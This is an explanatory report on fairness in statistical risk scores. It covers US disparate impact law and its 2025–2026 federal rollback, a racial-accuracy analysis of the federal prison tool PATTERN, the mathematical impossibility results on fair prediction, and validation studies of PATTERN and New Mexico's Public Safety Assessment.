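Employment law began to use group statistics through a 1971 US Supreme Court case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black than white workers, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The court held that such requirements were illegal whatever the employer intended. Congress wrote this doctrine, known as disparate impact, into civil rights law in 1991, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts.

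A disparate impact case has up to three steps. The worker shows that a practice excludes one group much more than another. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve it as well with less impact.

The four-fifths rule helps with the first step. It comes from guidelines issued in 1978 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, and other agencies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies generally treat an impact ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose a screening tool passes 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants. The ratio is 35/50, or 0.7, so agencies would generally treat it as evidence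 of adverse impact. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on a small number of applicants.

A low ratio therefore starts an inquiry but does not decide it. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the law judges a scoring machine, like any older screening device, by whether it measures what the job requires (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*).

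Employers also have a practical reason to count selections rather than errors. They never find out how the people they rejected would have performed, so they cannot calculate a false positive rate. Prisons can calculate one because nearly everyone they score is eventually released, which allows the predictions to be checked.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish impact ratios for software that scores or classifies people for hiring or promotion and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the software. Fines are up to $500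 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

Under the city's rules, if the tool selects people, the auditor calculates the impact ratio from each group's selection rate. If it gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the overall median. Auditors do this by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so that averages do not hide a disadvantage specific to Black women, for example. The summary must also give the number of people in each group.

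The median method can miss disparities among the highest scorers. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, its tool could put equal shares of men and women in the upper half but almost no women in the top 5%, and the published ratio would still be close to 1.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though a rejected applicant could use the figure in a lawsuit. The audit also does not have to check whether the scores predict good work, which is the second step of a disparate impact case. Few employers have published an audit.

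### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. The order directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability and directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard, according to Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

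The most important change for courts, schools and benefit agencies concerns Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The disparate impact standard came from agency regulations, not the text of Title VI, and the Justice Department removed it from its own regulations in December 2025. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the department's rule also directs the attorney general to seek the same change at all other agencies. The Education Department followed in July 2026, and now treats a school policy that harms one group more than others as discrimination only if the discrimination is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

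The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals may not sue under these regulations. A parent who believes that a school's risk score unfairly targets Black pupils must now prove intentional discrimination or find a state law that helps. Courts can still consider statistics showing unequal impact as evidence of intent, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI*.

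In employment, the statute itself covers disparate impact, so agencies can decline to enforce that provision but cannot abolish it. The EEOC has decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded in an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the opinion does not amend the statute or bind courts, and workers and state agencies can still sue.

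The EEOC also plans to rescind the 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It had not completed the rescission by early December 2026, and the guidelines remain in effect until it does. Ogletree, a law firm that represents employers, warns that employers would lose the guidelines' safe harbour for properly validated tests but could still be sued.

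Less prominent parts of the plan could do more damage to measurement. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), the EEOC wants to end the yearly workforce reports by race and sex and the duty to keep records on the impact of hiring tests. Together, these requirements have given employers their legal basis for collecting applicants' race and sex. Local Law 144 takes its categories from the workforce report, and auditors can't calculate an impact ratio without knowing who belongs to which group.

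The Justice Department's main argument is that the guidelines pushed employers towards racial discrimination. An employer that risks liability whenever its ratio falls below 0.8 may quietly hire by race to keep the ratio up. According to Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), the department would count unequal results only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The worry about hidden quotas is reasonable, but a test of intent fits scoring tools badly. PATTERN overstates Black men's risk even though its designers left race out of the items, tried to narrow the racial gap, and could not plausibly be accused of wanting to keep Black men in prison.

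### PATTERN under each test

These employment rules do not apply to federal prisons, but their measures can be calculated for PATTERN from the published counts. The table uses three-year results on the general scale for men and again treats medium and high risk as flagged.

| Measure | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|
| Number of men | 14,750 | 10,869 |
| Base rate | 50% | 43% |
| AUC | 0.753 | 0.799 |
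| Positive predictive value | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| False positive rate | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| False negative rate | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Share at minimum or low risk | 41% | 62% |
| Impact ratio | 0.66 | 1 |
| Chance of the outcome at the same score | 6.6 percentage points lower | (comparison group) |

PATTERN is a strong predictor for both Black and white men as measured by AUC, though somewhat better for white men. But each group's AUC only compares men with others of the same race. If the Bureau of Prisons added 20 points to every Black man's score, thousands more would be rated medium or high risk, and neither AUC would change.

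Positive predictive value, the share of flags that were right, was 66% for Black men and 72% for white men, a modest gap. This measure leaves out everyone the tool did not flag, so it cannot show how likely a man who would have stayed out of trouble was to be flagged.

The gap in false positive rates is large. PATTERN flagged 2,994 of the 7,373 Black men without a new arrest or return (41%), compared with 1,172 of the 6,175 such white men (19%). The false positive rate doesn't account for how the rest of the group is spread along the scale. A group with more men at or above the cut point will usually have more false positives even if every score is accurate. The rate also leaves out the opposite mistake, which favoured white men. The tool rated 37% of the white men who did have a new arrest or return as minimum or low risk, compared with 23% of the Black men.

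The impact ratio of 0.66 (0.67 on the violence scale) would fail the four-fifths rule. The ratio does not depend on what the men did after release, so a prison that drew lots would have a ratio of 1. Higher base rates among Black men explain part of the gap, but a tool that made no mistakes would have had a ratio of 0.88.

The ratio also depends heavily on where one draws the line:

| Risk level | Black men with the outcome | White men with the outcome | Black men at this level or below | White men at this level or below | Impact ratio |
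|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 6.7% | 11.8% | 3.9% | 19.8% | 0.20 |
| Low | 29.7% | 32.3% | 41.0% | 62.0% | 0.66 |
| Medium | 55.3% | 63.1% | 69.9% | 81.2% | 0.86 |
| High | 75.6% | 80.4% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

PATTERN's ratio is 0.20 if the favourable result is a minimum rating, but it rises to 0.86, which passes, if the favourable result is any rating below high.

At every level, a smaller share of Black men than white men had the outcome, so the same label overstated Black men's risk relative to white men's. The rules on credits pool the minimum and low levels, which reverses the order because a much larger share of the white men in the pool had the minimum rating. In the pool, 27.5% of the Black men and 25.8% of the white men had the outcome. A reviewer who looked only at the pooled figures would conclude that a favourable rating slightly understated Black men's risk.

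The reviewers avoid this problem by testing for differential prediction with the full score. They use logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates the chance of a yes-or-no outcome from several factors at once, and enter both the score and the man's race. If a given score meant the same for Black and white men, adding race would not change the prediction. But Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to have the outcome than white men with the same score. In a further model, the reviewers found no sign that the gap in the odds changed along the scale.

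In the review's models, the odds rise 5% to 6% per point, so by a rough calculation the tool overrates Black men's risk by six or seven points relative to white men, about as much as one age band. If the 25-year-old with 43 points is Black, his risk is on average that of a white man with 36 or 37 points, who would be rated low risk and could earn the extra credits. This comparison holds only for the general scale, because the violence scale errs in the other direction for Black men.

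### Why the reviewers and their critics choose different measures

The reviewers put differential prediction first, in line with their field's current practice and with professional standards for educational and psychological tests. They accept that a tool may classify groups differently where risk really differs, but argue that the same score should mean the same risk for everyone. They also rely on a mathematical result that tools cannot equalise both predictive values and error rates when base rates differ. On this view, differences in false positive rates often reflect the populations more than any fault in the tool.

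This is a good argument against treating every gap in error rates as proof of bias, but a weaker one for calling the gap harmless. A prisoner who would never commit another crime cares little about how many flags are correct and much more about his own chance of being wrongly flagged, which was twice as high for Black men in his position. Since a flag here means fewer credits and a petition to the warden, critics have good reason to give false positives more weight.

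Other critics reject the data that all the accuracy measures rely on. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, argues that arrests measure police practices and priorities more reliably than they measure crime. Its statement in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022) describes "layers of bias", starting with errors in the tool and a skewed outcome, followed by skewed inputs and scoring choices. The ACLU argues that no one can settle whether the tool is fair until these problems are fixed.

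If the ACLU is right about arrests, PATTERN's record is worse than the table suggests. Some of the Black men whom the reviewers count as correctly flagged would have behaved no differently from white men whom the police left alone, so the true overprediction would be more than 6.6 percentage points. The impact ratio does not have this problem because it uses no outcome data.

The ACLU wanted PATTERN to predict convictions for new crimes. The Justice Department had declined to make this change in 2020, citing a lack of data and the need for comparisons with other agencies that count arrests. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a conviction measure, but the 2023 review gave no completion date. Counting convictions would exclude arrests that did not lead to one, but it would not remove the effect of police watching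 some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

The choice of measure also affects which remedy looks sensible. The Bureau could correct the overprediction directly by subtracting six or seven points from Black men's scores, but this would make race part of the score, which US courts rarely let governments do. Congress could raise the impact ratio by letting medium-risk prisoners earn the same credits as low-risk ones, which would increase the ratio on the general scale from 0.66 to 0.86. Among the Black and white men in the review, 2,682 who stayed out of trouble would have qualified for the better terms, along with 3,678 who did not. The scores would still overstate Black men's risk by the same amount.

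## What mathematics shows about fair risk scores

PATTERN's reviewers defend some of its unequal error rates with a mathematical result that takes only school algebra to prove. The same algebra gives an estimate of how much of PATTERN's racial gap the result accounts for.

### One equation for the error measures

In the first section's invented example, the base rate was 30%, the tool missed a third of the people with the outcome, and half of its flags were correct. Those three numbers determine its false positive rate. Among 1,000 people, the tool flags 200 correctly and 200 wrongly, so it wrongly flags 29% of the 700 people without the outcome.

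The same steps work for any tool. Let p be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value and FNR the false negative rate.

- Correct flags make up p × (1 − FNR) of everyone scored.
- For each correct flag there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
- Multiplying the two gives wrong flags as a share of everyone scored, and dividing by 1 − p gives them as a share of people without the outcome.

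The result is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This equation comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which followed a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score for reoffending. Critics of COMPAS cited its error rates, while its maker cited its predictive values. The equation can be checked against PATTERN's three-year results for men on the general scale, again counting medium and high risk as flagged.

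| | White men | Black men |
|---|---|---|
| p/(1 − p) | 0.432/0.568 = 0.76 | 0.500/0.500 = 1.00 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 | 0.34/0.66 = 0.52 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Reported false positive rate | 0.19 | 0.41 |

The small mismatch for Black men is due to rounding.

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate for two groups, the last two factors are identical, so the false positive rates differ in the same proportion as p/(1 − p). Groups with different base rates therefore cannot match on all three measures unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly, which makes the false positive rate zero for both. Perfect prediction would achieve this, and so would a tool that flagged only a few certain cases and missed the rest. No tool that predicts human behaviour comes close to either.

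### How much of PATTERN's gap this explains

Black men's false positive rate was 2.14 times that of white men. The equation splits this ratio into three factors: 1.32 from the difference in base rates, 1.32 from the lower predictive value of flags for Black men, and 1.23 from Black men's lower false negative rate. If PATTERN's predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would have been 25% for Black men and 19% for white men. The actual rate for Black men was 41%, so different base rates account for about 6 of the 22 percentage points between the groups.

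The base rates are reversed for women. According to the National Institute of Justice, 26.6% of Black women and 34.2% of white women had a new arrest or returned to custody within three years. Among women who did not, the tool wrongly flagged 13% of Black women and 11% of white women. If it had matched the two groups on the other two measures, it would have wrongly flagged only about 8% of the Black women, so the difference in base rates cannot explain their higher rate.

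Under the theorem, a tool has to fail only one of the three measures, but PATTERN fails all three. Its designers could have chosen which one to give up. Chouldechova lists the options as unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal predictive values, and suggests that unequal predictive values may be best in some cases. An agency can choose among them by setting a different cut point for each group. The published counts show what would have happened if the Bureau of Prisons had flagged Black men only from 55 points, where high risk starts, and still flagged white men from 40.

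| | Black men, flagged from 40 points | Black men, flagged from 55 points | White men, flagged from 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 41% | 15% | 19% |
| Positive predictive value | 66% | 76% | 72% |
| False negative rate | 23% | 55% | 37% |

Some cut point between 40 and 55 would have given Black men the same false positive rate as white men, and a flag would have meant nearly the same for both groups. But the tool would have missed roughly half of the Black men who had a new arrest or return, compared with 37% of the white men who did. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how bad it is to keep a harmless man in prison longer, compared with giving extra credits to one who will be arrested again. Separate cut points would also make the decision depend on race, which would raise the same legal problems as correcting the scores directly.

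More groups make the problem harder. PATTERN's reviewers track five groups, and the base rates for men range from 28% for Asian men to 72% for Native American men. If a tool had equal predictive values and equal false negative rates for these two groups, it would wrongly flag Native American men who would not reoffend almost seven times as often as Asian men who would not reoffend.

### The theorem for whole scores

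All of this depends on a cut point. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for the scores themselves, treating each score as a probability between 0 and 1. They asked for three things:

- Calibration within each group: among people with a score of 0.3, 30% have the outcome, whichever group they belong to.
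- Balance for people without the outcome: their average score is the same in both groups.
- Balance for people with the outcome: their average score is also the same in both groups.

The proof starts from what calibration does to the total. Ten people with a score of 0.3 add 3 to the sum of the scores, and three of them have the outcome. Adding up everybody this way, the sum of the scores equals the number of people with the outcome, so a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Call the average score of people without the outcome x, and of people with it y. The group's average is also (1 − p) × x + p × y. Setting this equal to p and rearranging gives:

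x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If a risk score is calibrated and two groups have different base rates, people who reoffend can have the same average score in both groups only if the average for people who do not reoffend differs. Suppose people who reoffend average 0.6 in both groups. With PATTERN's base rates, Black men who do not reoffend would average 0.40, and white men who do not reoffend would average 0.30.

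All three conditions can hold together in two cases. One is perfect prediction, where y is 1 and x is 0 for everyone. The other is equal base rates, where even a tool that gives everybody the same score can meet all three conditions, though it cannot tell people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of these cases, so better statistics cannot remove the conflict while base rates are far apart and prediction is poor.

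The proof also applies to human judgement, so replacing the tool with a parole board that puts people into risk classes by instinct would not avoid these limits.

### The case for one threshold

The theorems show that the measures conflict, but not how much each one matters. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) argues that unequal error rates are mostly a distraction. On its account, detention is worthwhile when a person's risk, multiplied by the benefit of preventing a crime, exceeds the harm of detaining them. If the benefit is twice the harm, a court should detain people whose risk is above 50%. Neither the benefit nor the harm depends on the person's group, so everybody should face the same threshold.

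Even with perfect risk estimates, this rule leads to unequal error rates. Suppose each group has 100 people, everyone's true risk is either 20% or 60%, the tool reports that risk correctly, and a court detains anyone whose risk is 50% or higher.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk, all flagged | 50 | 20 |
| People with a 20% risk, none flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
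| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60, or 33% | 8 of 72, or 11% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40, or 25% | 16 of 28, or 57% |

The false positive rate in group A is three times as high because more of its members are above the threshold. Statisticians call this infra-marginality. The error rates reflect everyone on one side of the threshold, whereas unfair treatment would show up at the threshold itself. To raise group B's rate to 33%, the court would have to detain 20 people with a 20% risk. To lower group A's rate to 11%, it would have to release two thirds of the people with a 60% risk. Either way, the court would treat people with the same risk differently because of their group.

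Corbett-Davies and Goel also criticize calibration, which they consider desirable but too easy to satisfy. A bank that wants to avoid lending to minorities could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore their income and credit history. If residents of different races default at the same average rate within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, but the bank would still turn down creditworthy minority applicants who live in poorer areas. An agency can produce the same result without bad intent by leaving out data that would have distinguished low-risk people from high-risk ones.

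Their argument has two weak points, which they acknowledge. First, the costs may differ between groups. If detention does more damage in communities that have already lost many people to prison, a higher threshold for those communities could be justified. Second, the risk estimates have to be accurate. PATTERN overrates Black men's risk relative to white men's, so a single cutoff score applies a stricter risk threshold to Black men. The tool is therefore unfair by this standard too.

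### Why error rates still matter

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that the two kinds of measure are relevant to different questions. Equal predictive value bears on what an official should believe about a person with a given score. Fairness usually concerns what the official then does to people, so equal predictive value is not enough to establish it.

The article illustrates the gap with an invented parole tool. Of 100 people in one group, the tool correctly flags 60, wrongly flags 20, misses 6 who would reoffend and correctly clears 14. For 100 people in the other group, the numbers are 16, 5, 22 and 57. About three quarters of the flags are correct in both groups. But the tool flags 59% of the people in the first group who would not have reoffended, compared with 8% in the second.

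Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it shows which way a tool tends to err for each group. PATTERN's general scale made 1.8 false positives for every false negative among Black men, but only 0.7 among white men, so its errors were usually too harsh on Black men and too lenient on white men.

In Hellman's account, a gap like this is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool adds to an earlier injustice, but it does not prove unfairness. Even the flawless tool in the last table has such a gap, with a ratio of 2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The ratio can therefore justify a closer review, but it cannot predict the result.

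The article favours making the tool more accurate. One way to do this is to include race in the model's data, so that it can learn which other items predict well for each racial group. For example, if unstable housing predicts reoffending for white people but not for Black people, counting it against everyone adds error only for Black people. Designers tend to avoid including race because they assume the law forbids it, but Hellman argues that US constitutional law is less strict than they think. PATTERN already does something similar for sex, with separate scales for men and women. Corbett-Davies and Goel support this practice because women tend to reoffend less than men with similar records, so a shared scale would overstate women's risk.

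### Changing what the score does

The impossibility theorems treat the decision that a risk score informs as fixed. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2021) treats them as a limit on reform through algorithm design, and looks for ways around that limit in the decisions and social conditions surrounding a tool.

A second formula by Chouldechova shows why this can work. Suppose flagged people get a heavier penalty and everyone else a lighter one. Among people who would not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average penalties is:

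(heavier penalty − lighter penalty) × difference in false positive rates

The theorems constrain only the second factor, and legislators control the first. For PATTERN, the penalty is a loss of credits, which eventually comes to 60 days over twelve thirty-day periods. Multiplied by the 22-point difference in false positive rates, this means that Black men who would stay out of trouble would earn about 13 fewer days a year than white men who would, if every man were eligible for credits. Giving medium-risk prisoners the better rate would reduce this gap to about 5 days, and giving it to everyone would remove it, without a change to any score. (The real gap is larger, since flagged prisoners also need the warden's approval to use their credits.)

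If the penalty was doing some good, making it smaller would lose some of that benefit. Congress offered the extra credits partly to reward prisoners for lowering their risk, and giving them to everyone would remove that incentive. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, would settle such questions by estimating how an automated decision changes the distribution of welfare between and within groups. Kasy argues that most definitions of bias reflect the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit, more than those of disadvantaged people. Estimating welfare takes much more evidence than counting errors, and an agency that has only scores and arrest records cannot do it.

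### When the records are wrong

Every calculation so far has treated the recorded outcome as the truth, but it is often wrong. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so many people whom a study counts as law-abiding may have offended without being caught. If police miss the same share of offences in every group, risk scores are too low for everyone but still comparable across groups. Label bias arises when police miss a larger share of offences in some groups than in others.

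Suppose that 30% of people in both a suburb and a city centre commit an offence within three years. Police record 50% of the offences in the suburb and 75% in the centre, where they patrol more. The recorded base rates are therefore 15% and 22.5%. A score that correctly predicts recorded offences will rate people in the centre as 1.5 times as risky as those in the suburb, although both groups offend equally often.

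The error is hard to detect from the records. Suppose that in both places a quarter of the people have a 60% chance of offending and everyone else has a 20% chance. The records show an offence for 30% of the higher-risk quarter in the suburb and 45% in the centre. If a court detains everyone with a score of at least 40%, it detains a quarter of the people in the centre and nobody in the suburb. The score still passes any calibration test that uses the records, because 45% of the people with a score of 45% have a recorded offence.

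A comparison of error rates would show a false positive rate of 18% in the centre and zero in the suburb. The designers could answer that the base rates differ and that the theorems make such gaps unavoidable. Their mathematics would be correct, but their conclusion would be wrong because the true base rates are the same.

A tool that gave people their true risk of 60% or 20% in both places would do worse in the review. Reviewers would see that people in the centre had recorded offences more often than suburban people with the same score. They would report that the tool underpredicted risk in the centre, and might recommend raising the scores there.

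PATTERN's violence scale underpredicts Black men's arrests for violence by about 5 percentage points relative to white men's. The scale may be too lenient toward Black men, or the share of violent offences that leads to arrest may be higher for Black men. The same doubt applies to general recidivism. If police recorded Black men's offences 16% more often than white men's, the two groups could have offended equally often and still produced base rates of 50% and 43%. Arrest data alone cannot show whether that happened.

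Courts faced this problem long before they dealt with algorithms. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), which Hellman discusses, Oklahoma cited drunk-driving arrests to defend a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but men only at 21. Justice William Brennan doubted the figures because police might arrest a reckless young man but have a young woman who had done the same "chivalrously escorted home".

To reduce the effect of biased policing, designers often predict arrests for violence, which researchers believe depend less on police discretion than arrests for minor drug offences do. Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution beyond choices like this. But flags for violence are less reliable because violent arrests are rarer. PATTERN's flags for men were right 68% of the time on the general scale and 32% of the time on the violence scale.

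### Ranking people for scarce help

When a score decides who gets help, the budget matters as much as the tool. If 300 pupils in a district are going to drop out and the district can tutor only 100, even perfect predictions would leave at least 200 of them without tutoring. The equation for error rates still holds, but the number of tutoring places determines the cutoff score.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways of handing out places. Under strict ranking, an agency sorts people into categories by need and, starting from the top, serves each category fully before moving to the next, until the places run out. People in the last category reached have an equal chance of getting one of the remaining places, and people in lower categories get none. Under weighted shares, each category gets a fixed fraction of the places, so everyone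 has some chance.

Suppose a district has 500 pupils from the north side and 500 from the south side. The tool puts 100 pupils in the highest risk category, 80 of them northern, and 400 in the next category, half from each side. The district ranks pupils strictly by risk category.

| Places | Northern pupils served | Southern pupils served | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 4% | 12 points | 4.0 |
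| 500 | 56% | 44% | 12 points | 1.3 |

The difference is the same in both rows, so an administrator who tracks it would see no change after a budget cut from 500 places to 100. A southern parent would see a large change, because a northern child was 1.3 times as likely as a southern child to get help before the cut and is four times as likely after it. Moon and Guha show that under strict ranking this ratio can become extremely large when money is short, depending on how few members of a group are in the top category. PATTERN's impact ratio similarly falls when only a minimum rating counts as the favourable result.

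Weighted shares reduce the effect. If the district gave 50 of its 100 places to the top category, 30 to the next and 20 to everyone else, about 13% of northern and 7% of southern pupils would get tutoring, a ratio of 1.8. But 50 of the 100 highest-risk pupils would get no tutoring, whereas strict ranking would have given it to all of them.

The paper's example uses shelter data from a large North American city in October 2024. It assumes that the city puts families ahead of single adults for permanent housing and can house 5% of the people in shelters. Refugees are more likely than others to be in shelters as families, so strict ranking would house 5.5% of them and 4.4% of everyone else. The difference is about one percentage point, but a refugee's chance is 26% higher. The ratio of the two rates, 0.79, would barely count as evidence of adverse impact under the four-fifths rule for hiring.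 Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults would halve refugees' advantage to 13%.

Moon and Guha acknowledge that the weights in that example are arbitrary. Their model covers a single round in which places left over from one category go unused. They do not reject prioritisation, and they note that a lottery can be hard to defend when some people need help far more than others. In their model, the disparities arise even though everyone in a category has the same chance of being served, so checking a tool for biased treatment within each category would not find them.

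## Validation studies of accuracy across groups

Theorems can show which error rates must differ, but researchers need records of real people to measure how far a particular tool errs, and for whom. In a validation study, they score a group of people, wait for a fixed period, and compare the scores with the outcomes that police, courts or colleges recorded. They can also use old files to calculate the score each person would have had. This is quicker, and it avoids a problem that arises once an agency acts on its scores. A high score may bring closer supervision, which may prevent an offence and make a correct rating look wrong.

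### PATTERN's 2023 review

The 2023 review of PATTERN, which the National Institute of Justice published in August 2024, included only people who had left federal prison before the tool came into use. The reviewers excluded people whom another authority was waiting to take into custody, people known to have died, and 2,424 others, most of whom had entered prison before September 2006. That last exclusion removed many of the people with the longest sentences, so the review provides little evidence of how well the tool works for them.

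Over three years, the AUC ranged from 0.745 for the women's violence scale to 0.776 for the women's general scale. These figures use each person's last score before release, but prisoners also earn credits based on earlier scores, which predict less well. On the general scale, the AUC for Black men rose from 0.704 at the first assessment to 0.753 at the last, while the AUC for white men rose from 0.776 to 0.799. The first-assessment AUC for Black men is below the reviewers' threshold of 0.714 for a strong predictor.

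The reviewers then compared people from different groups with the same score. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less likely each group was to have the recorded outcome than white people of the same sex. A minus sign means the tool overpredicted the group's risk relative to white people. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Group | Men, general | Men, violence | Women, general | Women, violence |
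|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |

The general scale overpredicts risk for Black men and the violence scale underpredicts it, unless label bias explains the gap on the violence scale. The overprediction is harder to fix because a prisoner's final level is the higher of the two. Of the 35,136 men in the review, 14,421 were medium or high risk on both scales, and only 2,445 were medium or high risk on the general scale alone. Lowering only the general scores would therefore move at most 2,445 men of all races into the group that earns extra credits.

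The tool's largest error was for Native American men, whose general risk it underpredicted by 12.5 points. Of the 493 it rated minimum or low risk, 53% were rearrested or returned to custody, compared with 27% of all men with those ratings. Too low a rating helps a prisoner who wants to use his credits, but it hurts him if staff prioritise higher-risk people for courses. Native American men already took part less in programmes. About 64% had completed none, compared with 44% of white men, and 82% had a recorded need for drug treatment but had completed none, compared with 53% of white men.

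Some groups are too small to test. Only one of the 96 Asian women had a new arrest for violence, so the AUC of 0.716 reported for them on the violence scale is almost meaningless. The scale also did poorly for women as a whole. It missed 76% of the 285 women who were later arrested for violence, and 82% of the women it flagged had no such arrest.

### Attempts to close the gaps

The tool's overprediction of risk for Black men and women has grown. For Black women it rose from 6.9 points among people released in the year ending September 2018 to 7.9 points a year later. For Hispanic men it fell from about 6 points to 4.3. The reviewers suggest that changing arrest rates may have contributed, but note that the tool already overpredicted Black women's risk in the data used to build it.

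The Justice Department rebuilt the tool with corrected data as version 1.3, which neither reduced nor worsened the problem. New cut points in 2022 could not fix it either, because two men with the same score still have different chances of a new arrest wherever the cut points are set. The statistician Greg Ridgeway joined the review team in 2023 to help look for other methods.

The remaining hope is to predict convictions instead of arrests. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was too soon to tell whether researchers could collect and use the necessary data.

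The next review was supposed to cover people released in the year to September 2020, the first group whom prison staff had scored before release. The reviewers warned that its results would be hard to interpret because the pandemic affected both early releases and policing. The review had not appeared by January 2026, when GAO still described the August 2024 report as the most recent. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* page lists a September 2024 report with almost the same title, but it is about SPARC-13, the tool that assesses prisoners' needs. The department had therefore fallen behind the First Step Act's yearly schedule.

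### The Public Safety Assessment

Judges in many US courts see a risk score when they decide whether to release someone before trial. One of the most widely used tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts use the tool.

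The PSA makes three predictions from nine factors, two of which have a variant. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the factors.

| Prediction | Factors that count |
|---|---|
| Missing a court date | Pending charge at the time of arrest; any prior conviction; missed court date in the past two years; older missed court date |
| New arrest | Age; pending charge; prior misdemeanour conviction; prior felony conviction; prior violent conviction; missed court date in the past two years; prior sentence to incarceration |
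| New violent arrest | Current violent offence; current violent offence at age 20 or younger; pending charge; any prior conviction; prior violent conviction |

Race, address, income and employment do not count. Court staff add up the points and convert them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The third prediction is a yes-or-no flag for violence.

Each jurisdiction draws up its own matrix to turn the scores into conditions of release, so the same person could face strict supervision in one county and none in another. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, the matrix used to list "detain" or release with maximum conditions for the highest combinations of scores. In April 2023, officials replaced this with the strictest level of supervision because the tool was not meant to recommend detention (Severson and Ferguson, 2024, *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo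 County's Public Safety Assessment*).

### Testing the PSA in New Mexico

By December 2025, 12 of New Mexico's 13 judicial districts used the PSA. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) set out to validate it statewide for the courts' administrative office. They received 53,268 cases but could use only 10,872 felony cases from two districts, mainly because jail records elsewhere were unreliable. Release logs were missing for at least 40% of cases, and some existing logs were handwritten or badly scanned.

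In the cases that remained, outcomes got steadily worse as scores rose.

| Score | Appeared in court | No new arrest or charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 83.2% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 72.8% | 79.7% |
| 4 | 63.3% | 71.9% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| 6 | 48.5% | 59.6% |

Even at the highest score, almost half of the defendants appeared in court, and six in ten had no new arrest or charge.

The tool's AUC was 0.713 for missed court dates and 0.678 for new arrests. The researchers call an AUC above 0.71 good, but neither district reached that for missed court dates on its own (0.704 and 0.700). Santa Fe's district has both higher average scores and more missed court dates, which probably explains why the combined AUC is higher than either district's.

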